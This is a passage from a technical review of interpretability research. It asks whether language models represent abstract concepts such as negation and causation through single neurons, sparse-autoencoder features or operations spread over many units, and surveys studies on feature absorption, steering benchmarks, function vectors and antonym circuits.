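They used the J-lens, a technique from Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, to read the output vectors. Elie's *J-space, open models* explains the underlying measurement, which involves nudging the residual stream at some layer, recording how the final layer moves, and averaging over many prompts and positions. This produces a matrix J of the layer's typical influence on the output. Multiplying a neuron's output vector w by J gives its typical effect on the final vector,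 and comparing this effect with the stored vector for each token gives a list of words. The averaging matters because later layers can transform what an early neuron writes.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is compatible with the older finding that neurons fire on unrelated inputs, since a neuron can add the same thing to the residual stream in response to each of them. When Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model.

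They also tested how facts are stored. They usually had to alter many neurons to make a model answer a factual question wrongly, but most of these neurons represented something related to the fact. So a neuron can be interpretable even if it isn't the only place where the model stores a piece of information, and the same could be true of an abstract concept.

In a companion piece, Shone and Dunlap selected neurons by both their inputs and outputs and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword or similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding the neurons' output vectors steered the model about as well as trained methods did. Harmfulness covers many topics, so this is some evidence that neurons are useful for categories broader than a place or a name.

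For negation, however, a neuron's effect on the output is limited evidence of what it represents. A neuron that makes the word "not" more likely is easy to recognise, but it might only be completing a phrase. A neuron that helps the model respond to "What is not the capital of Spain?" might instead make "Paris" more likely. Judged by its effect on the output, it would look like a neuron for Paris, but the inputs that activate it would make it look like a neuron for questions containing "not". Finding out what it does would require examining both, and then intervening on the neuron.

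### Larger models and average losses

The sparsity result of Tigges and colleagues came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement in 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It measured how many neurons each model must keep for each token so that its loss rises by no more than 2.9%. In all four families of ordinary (dense) models, larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total.

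| Family | Sizes, in parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the total number of neurons grew 36-fold. Which trend matters more depends on the goal. The falling share supports the claim that neurons are selective, but someone who wants to understand a whole prediction would still have to read 286,000 labels one by one, even if every label were clear.

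These numbers are consistent with the 200 neurons that Arora and colleagues found for agreement. Their task only requires choosing between "has" and "have", whereas keeping the loss low requires preserving the model's probabilities for every possible next word. The narrower kind of experiment is more relevant to negation.

inneratom-ai also questions the 92.2% figure itself. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, called experts. It also has a shared expert that processes every token, and Goodfire's experiment left this one intact. Once it is included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons rather than 7.8%, or 12% if one ranks all the neurons together. In two other models of this kind, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had already sorted the tokens. inneratom-ai had not yet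 run that check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

A small increase in average loss also can't rule out severe damage to a rare function. If a model's loss is 2 nats per token, a 2.9% increase adds 0.058 nats. Spread evenly across all tokens, that would hardly be noticeable. But if all of the damage fell on 1% of the tokens, the loss on each of those tokens would rise by 5.8 nats, and the probability of the correct token would fall by a factor of about 330. There is no evidence that the ablation damaged negation in this way.

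### The choice of text

*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) raises the older worry about datasets again. It argues that an explanation is valuable when it predicts behaviour in unfamiliar situations, and asks which texts Goodfire used. It proposes testing neurons on gibberish, system prompts, malicious prompts and patterns that a model must learn from the prompt. It also suggests, as a useful minimum standard, that we should learn more about the model's behaviour from an explanation of a neuron than from reading the prompt.

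Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, treats this as a measurement problem. A neuron's average response to a concept depends on the collection of texts over which one takes the average, so the researcher should specify that collection and check how much the result changes when the texts are drawn again. Wilam does this for elements of the programming language Python in the model OpenCoder-1.5B, using three sets of prompts. Set A contains the element in its proper role. Set B contains the same token in another role, for instance inside a comment. Set C is ordinary code. The neuron's score is

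(average over A − average over B) / σ

where σ is the spread of the neuron's activations on ordinary code.

The same design would work for "not". Suppose a neuron's average activation is 2.0 when "not" denies something, 1.7 when it doesn't (as in "not only"), and 0.2 on ordinary text, with a spread of 0.5. The difference between denial and ordinary text is 3.6 times the spread, but the difference between denial and other uses of "not" is only 0.6 times the spread, so the neuron mostly responds to the word itself.

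In Wilam's experiments, changing the proportions of the surrounding texts moved a typical profile (the list of scores for all neurons) 2.34 times as much as redrawing the prompts from the same distribution. Two researchers who used different mixes of text could therefore run the same analysis correctly and still disagree about which neurons respond to a concept.

### The search for abstract neurons

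Most of the neurons that researchers present as examples represent concrete things: places, people, ships and turns of phrase. None of the four 2026 studies shows that a neuron represents negation or causation, although some neurons come closer than the "Colorado" neuron does.

The labels in the agreement circuits of Arora and colleagues include several with a logical flavour. A language model wrote them automatically, separately for each side of a neuron:

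| Neuron | Positive side | Negative side |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 23, no. 5918 | "each", "one", "every one" | "none of", "none" |
| Layer 15, no. 7096 | "or" after nouns | certainty or identity |
| Layer 22, no. 4588 | uncertainty or conditionality | pronouns and relative pronouns |
| Layer 25, no. 529 | uncertainty or clarification | Portuguese words such as "empresa" |

The neuron in layer 23 appeared in a circuit for choosing between singular and plural verbs. Words like "each" and "none" matter for that choice, so the neuron may not be a unit for quantity, even though it has "every" at one end and "none" at the other. The experiment did not test whether the neuron tracks what a sentence denies. The word lists place it on the first step of the ladder, or perhaps the second.

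The evidence for grammatical number is stronger. One neuron in layer 17 of the same model fires on plural words in several languages, including English abbreviations such as "EVs" and an inflected Russian adjective. *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (2024) describes another neuron that is active only on sentences with plural subjects. These inputs have no word or topic in common, so a single neuron can respond to something quite abstract. Still, being plural is a property to detect, like being a dog, rather than an operator like "not".

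Abstract labels can also make a neuron sound more sophisticated than it is. *Darkness Visible* (2026) assigns neurons to dimensions such as "clausal continuation", "discourse coherence" and "argument structure". The evidence for "clausal continuation" is that the neuron fires on "and", "but" and "also" in the middle of clauses but not at clause boundaries. A neuron that treats "but" like "and" isn't tracking the contrast that "but" often marks. The "argument structure" neuron supposedly marks semantic roles, which would be relevant to causation, but the examples given ("leadership", "validity" and "one of the") don't obviously mark such roles.

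*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* describes a neuron whose gate detects negation and polarity. Its positive activations promote the words "negative" and "positive", along with minus signs and the punctuation that closes lines of code. A neuron that helped to negate "the door is locked" would instead have to promote something about open doors.

A large atlas of neurons might include abstract ones that nobody has picked out as examples, but the method used to build it limits what it can reveal. *Neuron Persona Library* records how Qwen3-8B answered "Who are you?" when the output vector of each of its 442,368 neurons was added to the residual stream and, separately, subtracted from it. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, or about 4%, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. Adding one neuron's vector made it answer that it was a smallpox virus. The question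 contains no statement to negate and doesn't ask about a cause, so even a perfect negation neuron might have produced nothing unusual.

In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) searched without deciding in advance what to look for. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on 10 million prompts, recorded which neurons most affected each prediction, and grouped neurons that repeatedly mattered together. On new prompts, they tested whether removing a group changed the prediction, and whether keeping the group while removing nearly all other neurons in the same layers preserved it. For 10.3% of the new prompts, at least one group of up to 128 neurons passed both tests, though it often accounted for the contribution of only a few layers.

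The search found thousands of groups. The researchers present 13 as examples, which do things like close parentheses, copy a filename from earlier in the text, choose the ending of "22nd" and multiply numbers. None of the 13 concerns negation or causation. One group of two neurons makes the word "fraction" less likely, but suppressing a word is different from denying a statement.

Even a rule as simple as following "an" with a word that starts with a vowel involves six neurons in six layers. Removing all six drastically changes most predictions, but removing any one has almost no effect, so an experimenter who ablated neurons one at a time would conclude that none of them mattered.

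*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) compared questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" with their negated versions in Gemma 3-12B. The 1% of neurons that contributed most to the change of answer, 3,533 in all, accounted for 39.7% of the total positive contribution. These neurons tended to promote the same answers within a category, such as "Paris" among cities, even when the questions excluded different answers. They respond to negation but do not compute which answer it rules out.

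For causation, *Unveiling Language Competence Neurons* (2024) used sentences such as "Gary scared Anna because he was violent" and "Gary feared Anna because she was violent". The verb indicates which person is the likely cause. The study selected the neurons in GPT-2-XL that contributed most to the preference for the expected pronoun. This procedure can find neurons that matter for the task, but it can't distinguish a neuron that represents causes from one that merely links "feared" with a pronoun for the second person named.

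The most convincing case of neurons carrying out an abstract operation is addition. Feucht and colleagues, cited by Shilov and colleagues, found 28 neurons in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B that perform addition both in sums and in questions about months, weekdays and hours. Like negation, addition applies to many different contents, and its result depends on them. The operation can be traced to particular neurons, but it takes 28 of them working together.

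## The case for learned features

A concept that takes many neurons to represent might still lie along a single direction in their combined activity, and researchers would not find it by studying the neurons one at a time. Dictionary learning lets them search for such directions without deciding in advance what the directions represent. It has found features for some fairly abstract concepts, such as mistakes in computer code. The main dispute is whether these features are the network's own units or partly products of the method.

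### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers run a model on a large body of text and record its activations at one place, such as the residual stream halfway through the model. They then train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small two-layer network, to reproduce each activation. The first layer turns the activation into a long list of numbers, one for each feature, and training pushes most of them to zero. The second layer has to rebuild the activation from the few features that remain.

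The first layer, the encoder, computes how active each feature is. For an activation x, the activation of feature i is

f_i = ReLU(e_i · x + b_i)

where training sets the vector e_i and the number b_i. The second layer, the decoder, multiplies each feature's direction d_i by the feature's activation and adds up the results, along with a constant vector b:

x̂ = b + f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + …

Training minimises the average of

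|x − x̂|² + λ (f_1 |d_1| + f_2 |d_2| + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty. The number λ sets how much sparsity matters compared with accuracy. The penalty includes the length of d_i because training could otherwise avoid the penalty by making every activation tiny and every direction very long.

The earlier example of superposition, with three concepts in two dimensions, shows what the penalty does. The concepts' vectors were A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87). Suppose that an SAE has these as its three directions, that b is zero, and that λ is 0.4. There are many ways to rebuild the activation (2, 0):

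| Activations of A, B, C | Rebuilt vector | Error | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 1 | (2, 0) | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 2, 0, 0 | (2, 0) | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1.8, 0, 0 | (1.8, 0) | 0.04 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| 0, 0, 0 | (0, 0) | 4 | 0 | 4.00 |

The first two rows both rebuild the vector perfectly, since A, B and C add up to zero, but the penalty is lower for the row with a single active feature. An encoder that uses the same three vectors, with each b_i at −0.2, produces the third row. The dot products are 2, −1 and −1, subtracting 0.2 gives 1.8, −1.2 and −1.2, and ReLU sets the negative numbers to zero.

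### Repairs to the basic design

The third row has the lowest total even though its copy is slightly wrong. The penalty reduces the number of active features, but it also makes them weaker than they should be. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) describes several designs that avoid this weakening.

A TopK SAE has no such penalty. It keeps the k largest activations at full strength and sets the rest to zero, but it uses the same number of features for simple and complicated tokens. BatchTopK relaxes this by fixing only the average number over a batch of tokens. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each feature, sets activations below it to zero and leaves those above it unchanged. With a threshold of 0.5 and no bias, feature A in the example would have an activation of 2 rather than 1.8. The JumpReLU penalty counts active features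 regardless of their strength, but researchers can't set the number of active features directly and have to try several values of λ.

An SAE describes the activations at one point in a model but doesn't show how the next layer transforms them. A transcoder addresses this by learning to predict an MLP layer's output from its input, also using only a few active features at a time. Researchers can then substitute the transcoder for the layer's neurons and trace a computation from feature to feature.

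Much of the later research uses dictionaries that companies have released openly. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope (2024) contains hundreds of JumpReLU SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. Gemma Scope 2 (2025) covers the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and includes transcoders.

### The first demonstration

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken and colleagues applied an SAE to a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. Their main dictionary had 4,096 features, eight for every neuron, and they trained it on 8 billion activations. Cunningham and colleagues published similar work on larger models at about the same time.

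One feature responds to Arabic script. Arabic script makes up only 0.13% of the training tokens, but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active and 98% of those where its activation is above 5. Removing the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. No single neuron responds specifically to Arabic script, and the neuron with the most similar activity responds to a mixture of non-English languages. A second model, trained from a different random starting point, had a feature whose activations correlated with this one's at 0.91.

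The researchers picked the Arabic feature partly because the script is easy for a computer to recognise. To find out whether ordinary features were as clear, one researcher rated 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. The rating took into account how specific and consistent an explanation was and whether it fitted the words the unit made more likely. A score above 8 meant a unit was quite interpretable, and 0 meant the rater couldn't guess what it represented. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons.

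In another test, a language model used a description of when a unit fires to predict which words the unit makes more likely. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. This is a useful check because SAE training uses only the activations, not their effect on the model's output.

These scores seem hard to reconcile with Cammarata's estimate that about 90% of neuron poles in a much larger model mainly do one thing. Bricken and colleagues sampled the whole range of activations, including weak ones, while the Goodfire studies of 2026 focused on the strong activations that affect the output most. That may explain part of the discrepancy. Arora and colleagues also found that neurons and SAE features gave equally compact accounts of verb agreement. The advantage of features over neurons is therefore less certain than it seemed in 2023.

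### Abstract features in Claude 3 Sonnet

The features in the one-layer model mostly represented scripts, formats and words in particular contexts. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) looked for more sophisticated features in Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They trained dictionaries with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the residual stream at the middle layer. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token.

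Many features responded to the same subject in several languages. Some also responded to it in images, although the dictionaries had been trained only on text. In a random sample, 82% of features had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in the earlier layers.

The feature for code errors is one of the most abstract. It first attracted attention by firing on a misspelled variable, "rihgt", in a short Python program. The researchers then ruled out simpler explanations one by one:

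- It also fired on similar mistakes in the languages C and Scheme, so it wasn't specific to Python.
- It did not fire on misspellings in English prose, so it wasn't a general detector of typos.
- It fired on division by zero and on invalid inputs to functions, so it wasn't limited to typos in code.

When they set the feature to a high value on a correct program, the model produced an error message. When they set it to a strongly negative value on a faulty program, the model predicted the output the program would have given without the fault. With a small change to the prompt, the model also rewrote the code correctly.

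This evidence is better than what exists for most neurons, since it covers both the inputs that activate the feature and the feature's effects. The feature also seems to represent more than particular words, because it responds to both division by zero and misspelled variables, which look nothing alike. But an error isn't the same as negation, and a program can crash without containing any negation. The researchers suspected that other features cover other kinds of error.

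A second feature comes closer to an operator. It fires on the name of a function that adds numbers, such as "bar", but not when the program defines "bar" as multiplication. It still fires if "bar" calls another function that performs the addition. When the researchers activated the feature on code without any addition, the model responded as though it had to add.

The addition feature activates according to what a function does, regardless of its name. Activating it also changes what the model computes, which nearly meets the requirement for the fourth step of the ladder. But the feature seems to indicate which operation the program calls for, while other parts of the model compute the sum. A feature for "not" might similarly indicate that a statement needs negating without representing the negated statement.

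The evidence is also one-sided because it mostly concerns specificity. In a later update, Anthropic researchers tested sensitivity for three of the features highlighted in 2024, which represented brain sciences, transit infrastructure and tourist attractions. They had a newer model rate how relevant each concept was to 160,000 short passages. The features mostly did not fire, even on passages rated 9 or 10. The brain-science feature, for example, did not fire at all on a passage about the regrowth of nerve fibres.

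Other features often fired on the passages these missed. The researchers suggest that a family of features may together represent a broad concept, though the families they found didn't account for every gap.

### Features that split

Larger dictionaries often divide a feature into narrower ones. With 512 features, the dictionary of Bricken and colleagues had a single feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. With 4,096, it had three. One responded mainly to letters, another to digits, and the third to strings that decode into ordinary text, a pattern that puzzled the researchers at first. In Claude 3 Sonnet, one feature for San Francisco in the smallest dictionary corresponds to two in the middle one and eleven in the largest.

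Splitting is more than a minor problem because the general feature often disappears when narrower ones form. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) explains that keeping both active incurs a larger sparsity penalty.

*Tree SAE* (2026) gives the example of a dictionary with separate features for commas and question marks but none for punctuation in general, a problem that gets worse as the dictionary grows.

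Bricken and colleagues see an advantage in splitting. A small dictionary can summarise a large one, and the narrower features can reveal distinctions that nobody thought to look for, as with the base64 strings. Researchers can also recombine a split concept by using several neighbouring features at once, as *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) does, but only if they can find all the features it was split into.

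### Features with holes

A more serious problem is that a general feature can remain but miss some cases. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a feature in Gemma 2 2B that seemed to represent words starting with "S". It fired on most such words but not on "short", which had its own feature.

The penalty explains why. Suppose the model represents "starts with S" and "short" as two perpendicular directions of length 1, and both are present on the word "short". An SAE can use a separate feature for each direction, or it can merge both into the "short" feature and leave the "starts with S" feature inactive on that word.

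| Word | Active with separate features | Penalty | Active after absorption | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| another "S" word | starts with S | λ | starts with S | λ |
| "short" | starts with S; "short" | 2λ | "short" | 1.41λ |

Both dictionaries rebuild the activations perfectly, but the second activates fewer features. Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption. They found it in a toy experiment where the correct answer was known, and in every SAE they tested on real language models, including hundreds of open SAEs. Wider and sparser dictionaries had more of it.

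They also checked that the model relied on the absorbed information. The feature for "short" pointed only slightly in the "starts with S" direction, but it activated so strongly that it contributed about as much of that direction as the main feature usually did. Ablating the "short" feature greatly weakened the model's preference for "S" as the first letter of "short". When the researchers first removed the feature's "starts with S" component, ablating the rest no longer had a significant effect.

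Absorption is easy to miss because everything the general feature fires on does start with "S". A feature for negation could have the same fault. If "don't know" is common enough to have its own feature, the general negation feature might not fire on it, and a researcher who read only the passages where the general feature fired would not notice.

Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption but don't eliminate it. They contain a series of nested dictionaries, each of which has to reconstruct the activations on its own. The smallest dictionary has room only for general features, so these have to reconstruct the activations without the narrower ones.

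### No final list

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a large enough dictionary would reveal an ideal set of features. Leask and colleagues call a set "canonical" if it is unique, complete and made of features that can't be divided further. They tested the conjecture by comparing dictionaries of different sizes for the small model GPT-2.

Some features improved the reconstruction when they were moved from a larger dictionary into a smaller one, which means that the smaller dictionary had been missing something. One of these features represented the phrase "make sure". Other features made the reconstruction worse because they duplicated what the smaller dictionary already contained.

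Next, they trained a second SAE on the directions of the 49,152 features in a dictionary, to test whether those directions were sums of simpler parts. The feature for Einstein broke down into parts for science, famous people, Germany and words beginning with a capital E, among others. Given only descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time. However, the parts accounted for only 55% of the variance in the directions.

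Leask and colleagues explain such combinations with an example of three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can have six features, one for each colour and shape, so a blue square activates two. A larger one can have nine features, one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. The larger dictionary is sparser, but it no longer has a feature for "blue".

They suggest trying several dictionary sizes and using whichever suits the task. That is reasonable for detecting or changing a behaviour, but less satisfying for finding out whether a network has a unit for "not", since the answer may depend on the dictionary's size. The features aren't arbitrary, though. When Bricken and colleagues matched the features of two separately trained models, the median correlation between matched features was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons.

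### What the dictionary leaves out

No dictionary reconstructs the activations completely. In Claude 3 Sonnet, the dictionaries explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. In the one-layer model, replacing the MLP activations with the SAE's reconstruction harmed the model's predictions 21% as much as removing the layer's output.

Larger dictionaries reduce the damage, which fell to 5.5% in the one-layer model with 131,072 features. But Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of London's boroughs in their largest dictionary, although the model could list them all. A concept generally needed to occur about once in every N tokens to have its own feature in a dictionary with N working features. Chris Olah compares the rare features that dictionaries have not recovered to dark matter.

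This limit on rare concepts shouldn't matter for negation, which is extremely common. If a dictionary has no feature for negation, the information is more likely spread over several features or contained in the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Researchers often add this missing part back when they steer a model, which keeps the model working normally but means that their features aren't the whole explanation.

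### Comparison with simpler methods

If features are the units that a model uses, they should be good for detecting and changing its behaviour. On the first-letter task, none of the SAEs that Chanin and colleagues tested detected letters as well as a linear probe trained on labelled examples. Some gap is to be expected, because the best SAE feature for "S" is a single feature that wasn't trained for this task. But absorption also makes such features fail to activate on some words they should detect, so the gap reflects a real weakness.

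Probes work only for concepts that someone has already thought of and labelled. Researchers can use an SAE to look for new ones, as *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) recommends. This advantage matters less for negation and causation, because researchers already know these concepts and can label examples of both.

For steering, the best-known comparison is AxBench, a benchmark that Wu, Arora and colleagues published in 2025. A language model gives each steered answer three scores from 0 to 2, for fluency, following the instruction and including the desired concept. The final score is their harmonic mean, which is zero if any of the three is zero. SAEs did badly, even against the simple method of subtracting the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it.

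In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argue that AxBench used the wrong features. They distinguish input features, which track patterns in the text, from output features, which affect what the model writes. Steering with an input feature for the word "primary" had little effect at moderate strength and made the model repeat "school" at high strength. Steering with an output feature for "hair" produced a sensible sentence about a girl's hair. Few features score highly as both input and output features.

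To find output features, the researchers strengthened each feature on a neutral prompt and measured how much more likely its associated words became. They then discarded features with low scores. These are the results for two layers of Gemma 2 9B:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA (small trained additions to the weights) | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Difference between averages | 0.322 | 0.158 |
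| SAE, as tested in AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, Arad and colleagues, all features | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, Arad and colleagues, strictest filter | 0.546 | 0.470 |

The filtered features score about three times as high as the SAEs in AxBench. But the researchers' unfiltered features also outscored the AxBench SAEs, so filtering itself improved scores by only 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31. Filtering also removes concepts that lack a good feature, which makes the average easier to raise.

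*From Input to Output* (2026) takes this into account by measuring the score at different shares of concepts kept. Its filter, which uses descriptions of both a feature's inputs and its effects, beat the output-score filter by 30.5% on a smaller Gemma model and beat using no filter by 23.2%. If both figures refer to the same measure, the output-score filter did slightly worse than no filter in this test.

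In *Steering LLMs?* (2026), Jørgensen and Hansen blame the labels instead. They matched features in Gemma 2 9B with the tags people gave to posts on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, such as "baseball". They kept the 50 best matches for each forum and chose a suitable steering strength for each feature. On several forums, the features steered the model about as well as LoRA, but overall, prompting worked better. Removing the output-score filter made only a modest difference.

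SAEs can steer well when researchers can pick concepts that have good features. AxBench is a harder test because its concepts are fixed in advance, as they are for someone looking for a negation feature. Even a well-labelled feature may be hard to use. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) could partly predict how much steering a feature needs from how close its direction is to those of other features.

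The tests also favour topics over operators. "Baseball" has a list of associated words, and a judge can easily see whether an answer mentions it. The effect of "not" depends on what it negates, so a feature for the operator might have no fixed list of words to promote. Its output score would be low, and the filter would discard it. Arad and colleagues found that features in the middle layers tend to score low on both input and output, and suggested that these features may have intermediate roles.

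### What sparsity does to common concepts

A feature for negation would be active often, and each activation would add to the penalty. An autoencoder could still learn the feature, because each activation would also reduce the reconstruction error. In a toy experiment by Chanin and colleagues, the autoencoder learned a perfect feature for a concept present in a quarter of all inputs, as long as that concept occurred independently of the other concepts.

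Negation always applies to something. Suppose that a model can affirm or deny 1,000 properties, such as "locked". A dictionary with one feature for each property and one for "not" needs 1,001 features, two of which are active in "not locked". A dictionary with separate features for each property and its negation needs 2,000, but only one is active in "not locked". As with the blue square, a larger dictionary makes the second arrangement more attractive.

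A dictionary of limited size might split negation between a general feature and features for particular phrases. If phrases that make up 40% of all negations had their own features, the general feature for "not" might cover only the other 60%, yet it would still look perfect in a test of specificity. This is a guess about negation, but other common items do split this way. One dictionary for the one-layer model had more than a hundred features for the word "the" in different contexts, such as mathematical writing.

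A feature for "not locked" may match a direction in the network itself, because an earlier layer may already have combined "not" and "locked". The dictionary alone isn't enough to tell whether the combination comes from the network or from the sparsity penalty. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) also presents an idealised theorem showing that sparsity can favour a simple word that accompanies a complex behaviour over the behaviour itself.

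SAEs learn some features that are active on more than 10% of tokens. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested whether these features were accidents of training. They removed the features' directions from the activations and trained a new SAE on what was left. It learned almost no features that were active this often, which suggests that the original ones reflected something in the model.

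Many of these features come in pairs that point in opposite directions. Feature activations can't be negative, so an SAE needs two features to cover both ends of one axis. An axis for affirmative and negated statements could appear as such a pair. Sun and colleagues identified several types, including position in a sentence, part of speech and the first letter of the next word, but not negation.

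Some of the pairs have no fixed meaning. In one text, the two features of a pair seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer. In another, the same features separated healthcare from a press conference. When the researchers steered with 11 such pairs, a language model given examples from the same text could nearly always match the result to one side of the pair. With examples from other texts, it found 53% to 80% of the results unclear. Sun and colleagues suggest that these features may track whichever idea is currently active. A single description based on many unrelated texts would miss this role, even if the role were the same in all of them.

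## The case for operations spread over many units

The 28 neurons that perform addition in Llama-3.1-8B suggest that a network may have a concept such as "not" or "causes" when its parts together act on other concepts in the right way, even if no single neuron or feature represents it. This view has several versions, and much of the evidence concerns antonyms. "The opposite of" isn't quite negation, but like "not", it applies to many different words and gives a different result for each.

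### Function vectors

As with "not", adding a fixed vector can't turn every word into its antonym, because adding it twice would have to restore the original word. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) proves this, but also reports a fixed vector that makes a language model produce antonyms.

The researchers started with prompts that list several pairs of opposites and end with a new word. They recorded the average output, at the end of these prompts, of every attention head, a part of an attention layer that moves its own information between tokens. Then they scrambled the pairs so the examples no longer showed the task, put back one head's average output at a time, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. They repeated this for many tasks and kept the ten most influential of the 448 heads in the model GPT-J. The sum of those ten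 heads' average outputs on antonym prompts is the function vector for antonyms.

When the researchers added this vector to a prompt containing only one word, GPT-J gave the correct antonym 48% of the time, counting only words whose antonyms it gets right when given examples. The vector also worked in ordinary sentences. Given the prompt 'The word "x", means', with a real word in place of x, GPT-J continued with the antonym 1.5% of the time without the vector and 55% of the time with it.

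This doesn't contradict the proof, because the vector triggers the operation without carrying it out. The vector has almost no effect near the end of the model, where it should work just as well if it only made certain words more likely. Converting it directly into words gives "lesser", "counterpart", "wrong", "negate" and "destroy", which suggest reversal in general. Todd and colleagues also constructed a vector that matched the original's top 100 words, and it produced antonyms only 5% of the time.

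They conclude that function vectors are references to functions, like the name a programmer uses to call a procedure stored elsewhere. The procedure is in the layers that follow, which explains why the vector stops working once the model has passed them. There would be no reason to expect this if the vector contained the whole operation. Although someone who favours learned features could claim a function vector as evidence because it is a single direction, the vector is useless without the procedure in those later layers.

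References to operations don't always combine well. The researchers added and subtracted function vectors to build one for naming the capital of the last country in a list. With this vector, GPT-J was right 60% of the time, compared with 32% when it worked from examples. With a similar vector for the antonym of the last word, it was right only 7% of the time, compared with 25% from examples.

*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) uses a different method to choose the heads and also finds function vectors in GPT-J and the newer Gemma 2 2B.

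### The opposite of "small"

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how a model finds an antonym. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, the prompt 'The opposite of "small" is' in English, French and Chinese. To trace the computation, they replaced the model's MLP neurons with 30 million transcoder features and drew a graph of which features influenced which others. The replacement only approximates the model, so they checked the graph by changing the features' activations in the model itself.

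The computation had three parts, and the researchers could change each one separately:

| Part | Location of its features | What the researchers put in instead | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation: antonym | Middle layers, last token | Synonym features | A synonym of "small" |
| Operand: small | Early layers, on the word "small" | Features for "hot" | An antonym of "hot" |
| Language | First few layers, last token | Features for another language | The same answer in that language |

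The synonym and "hot" features came from English prompts, but they still produced answers in the right language in French and Chinese. The graphs contained 27 features that the researchers classed as multilingual, and 20 of them were active on all three prompts.

Anthropic's summary of the study describes this as the same core features for smallness and "oppositeness" becoming active in different languages. This supports, to some extent, the view that learned features can represent abstract concepts. The antonym features don't depend on a particular word for "opposite", and replacing them changes the operation while leaving the operand alone, which wouldn't happen if they only detected a word.

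But there are several reasons not to call this a feature for the operation. The researchers replaced a whole group of features, which they describe as function vectors. The answer changed only when the synonym features were about four times as active as on a normal synonym prompt. The researchers also used the word "small" to find the synonym features, then tested them on "small" and its translations. The fourth step of the ladder requires an intervention that works for contents that weren't used to find the unit, and translating a word makes it only partly new content.

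The encoder vectors of the synonym and antonym features all have positive dot products with one another. The features therefore don't point in opposite directions, and flipping a sign wouldn't change one operation into the other.

The graphs also show that features for "small" lead to features for "large", but they leave out the most important part, which is how this happens, because the method treats the model's attention as fixed. Lindsey and colleagues say this might count as a counterexample to their approach. They got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes.

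### Where the reversal happens

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled much of this gap. An attention head gives each earlier token a score, and it copies more information from tokens with higher scores. The score depends on both the current token's vector x and the earlier token's vector y:

score = x · My

where M is a matrix that training has fixed. If x and y are each sums of features, the score is a sum of terms, one for every pair of features. Suppose that the current token has an "opposite" feature with an activation of 2, the earlier token has an "adjective" feature with an activation of 3, and M gives this pair a weight of 0.5. The pair then adds 2 × 0.5 × 3 = 3 to the score. If either feature is missing, it adds nothing.

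For the French version of the prompt, a limited set of heads carried the step from "small" to "large". Their attention scores depended on "opposite" features at the current token and "adjective" features at the earlier one. When the researchers suppressed the "opposite" features, the model predicted "petit" (small) and synonyms such as "faible" instead of "grand" (large). Suppressing the "adjective" features had a similar but smaller effect.

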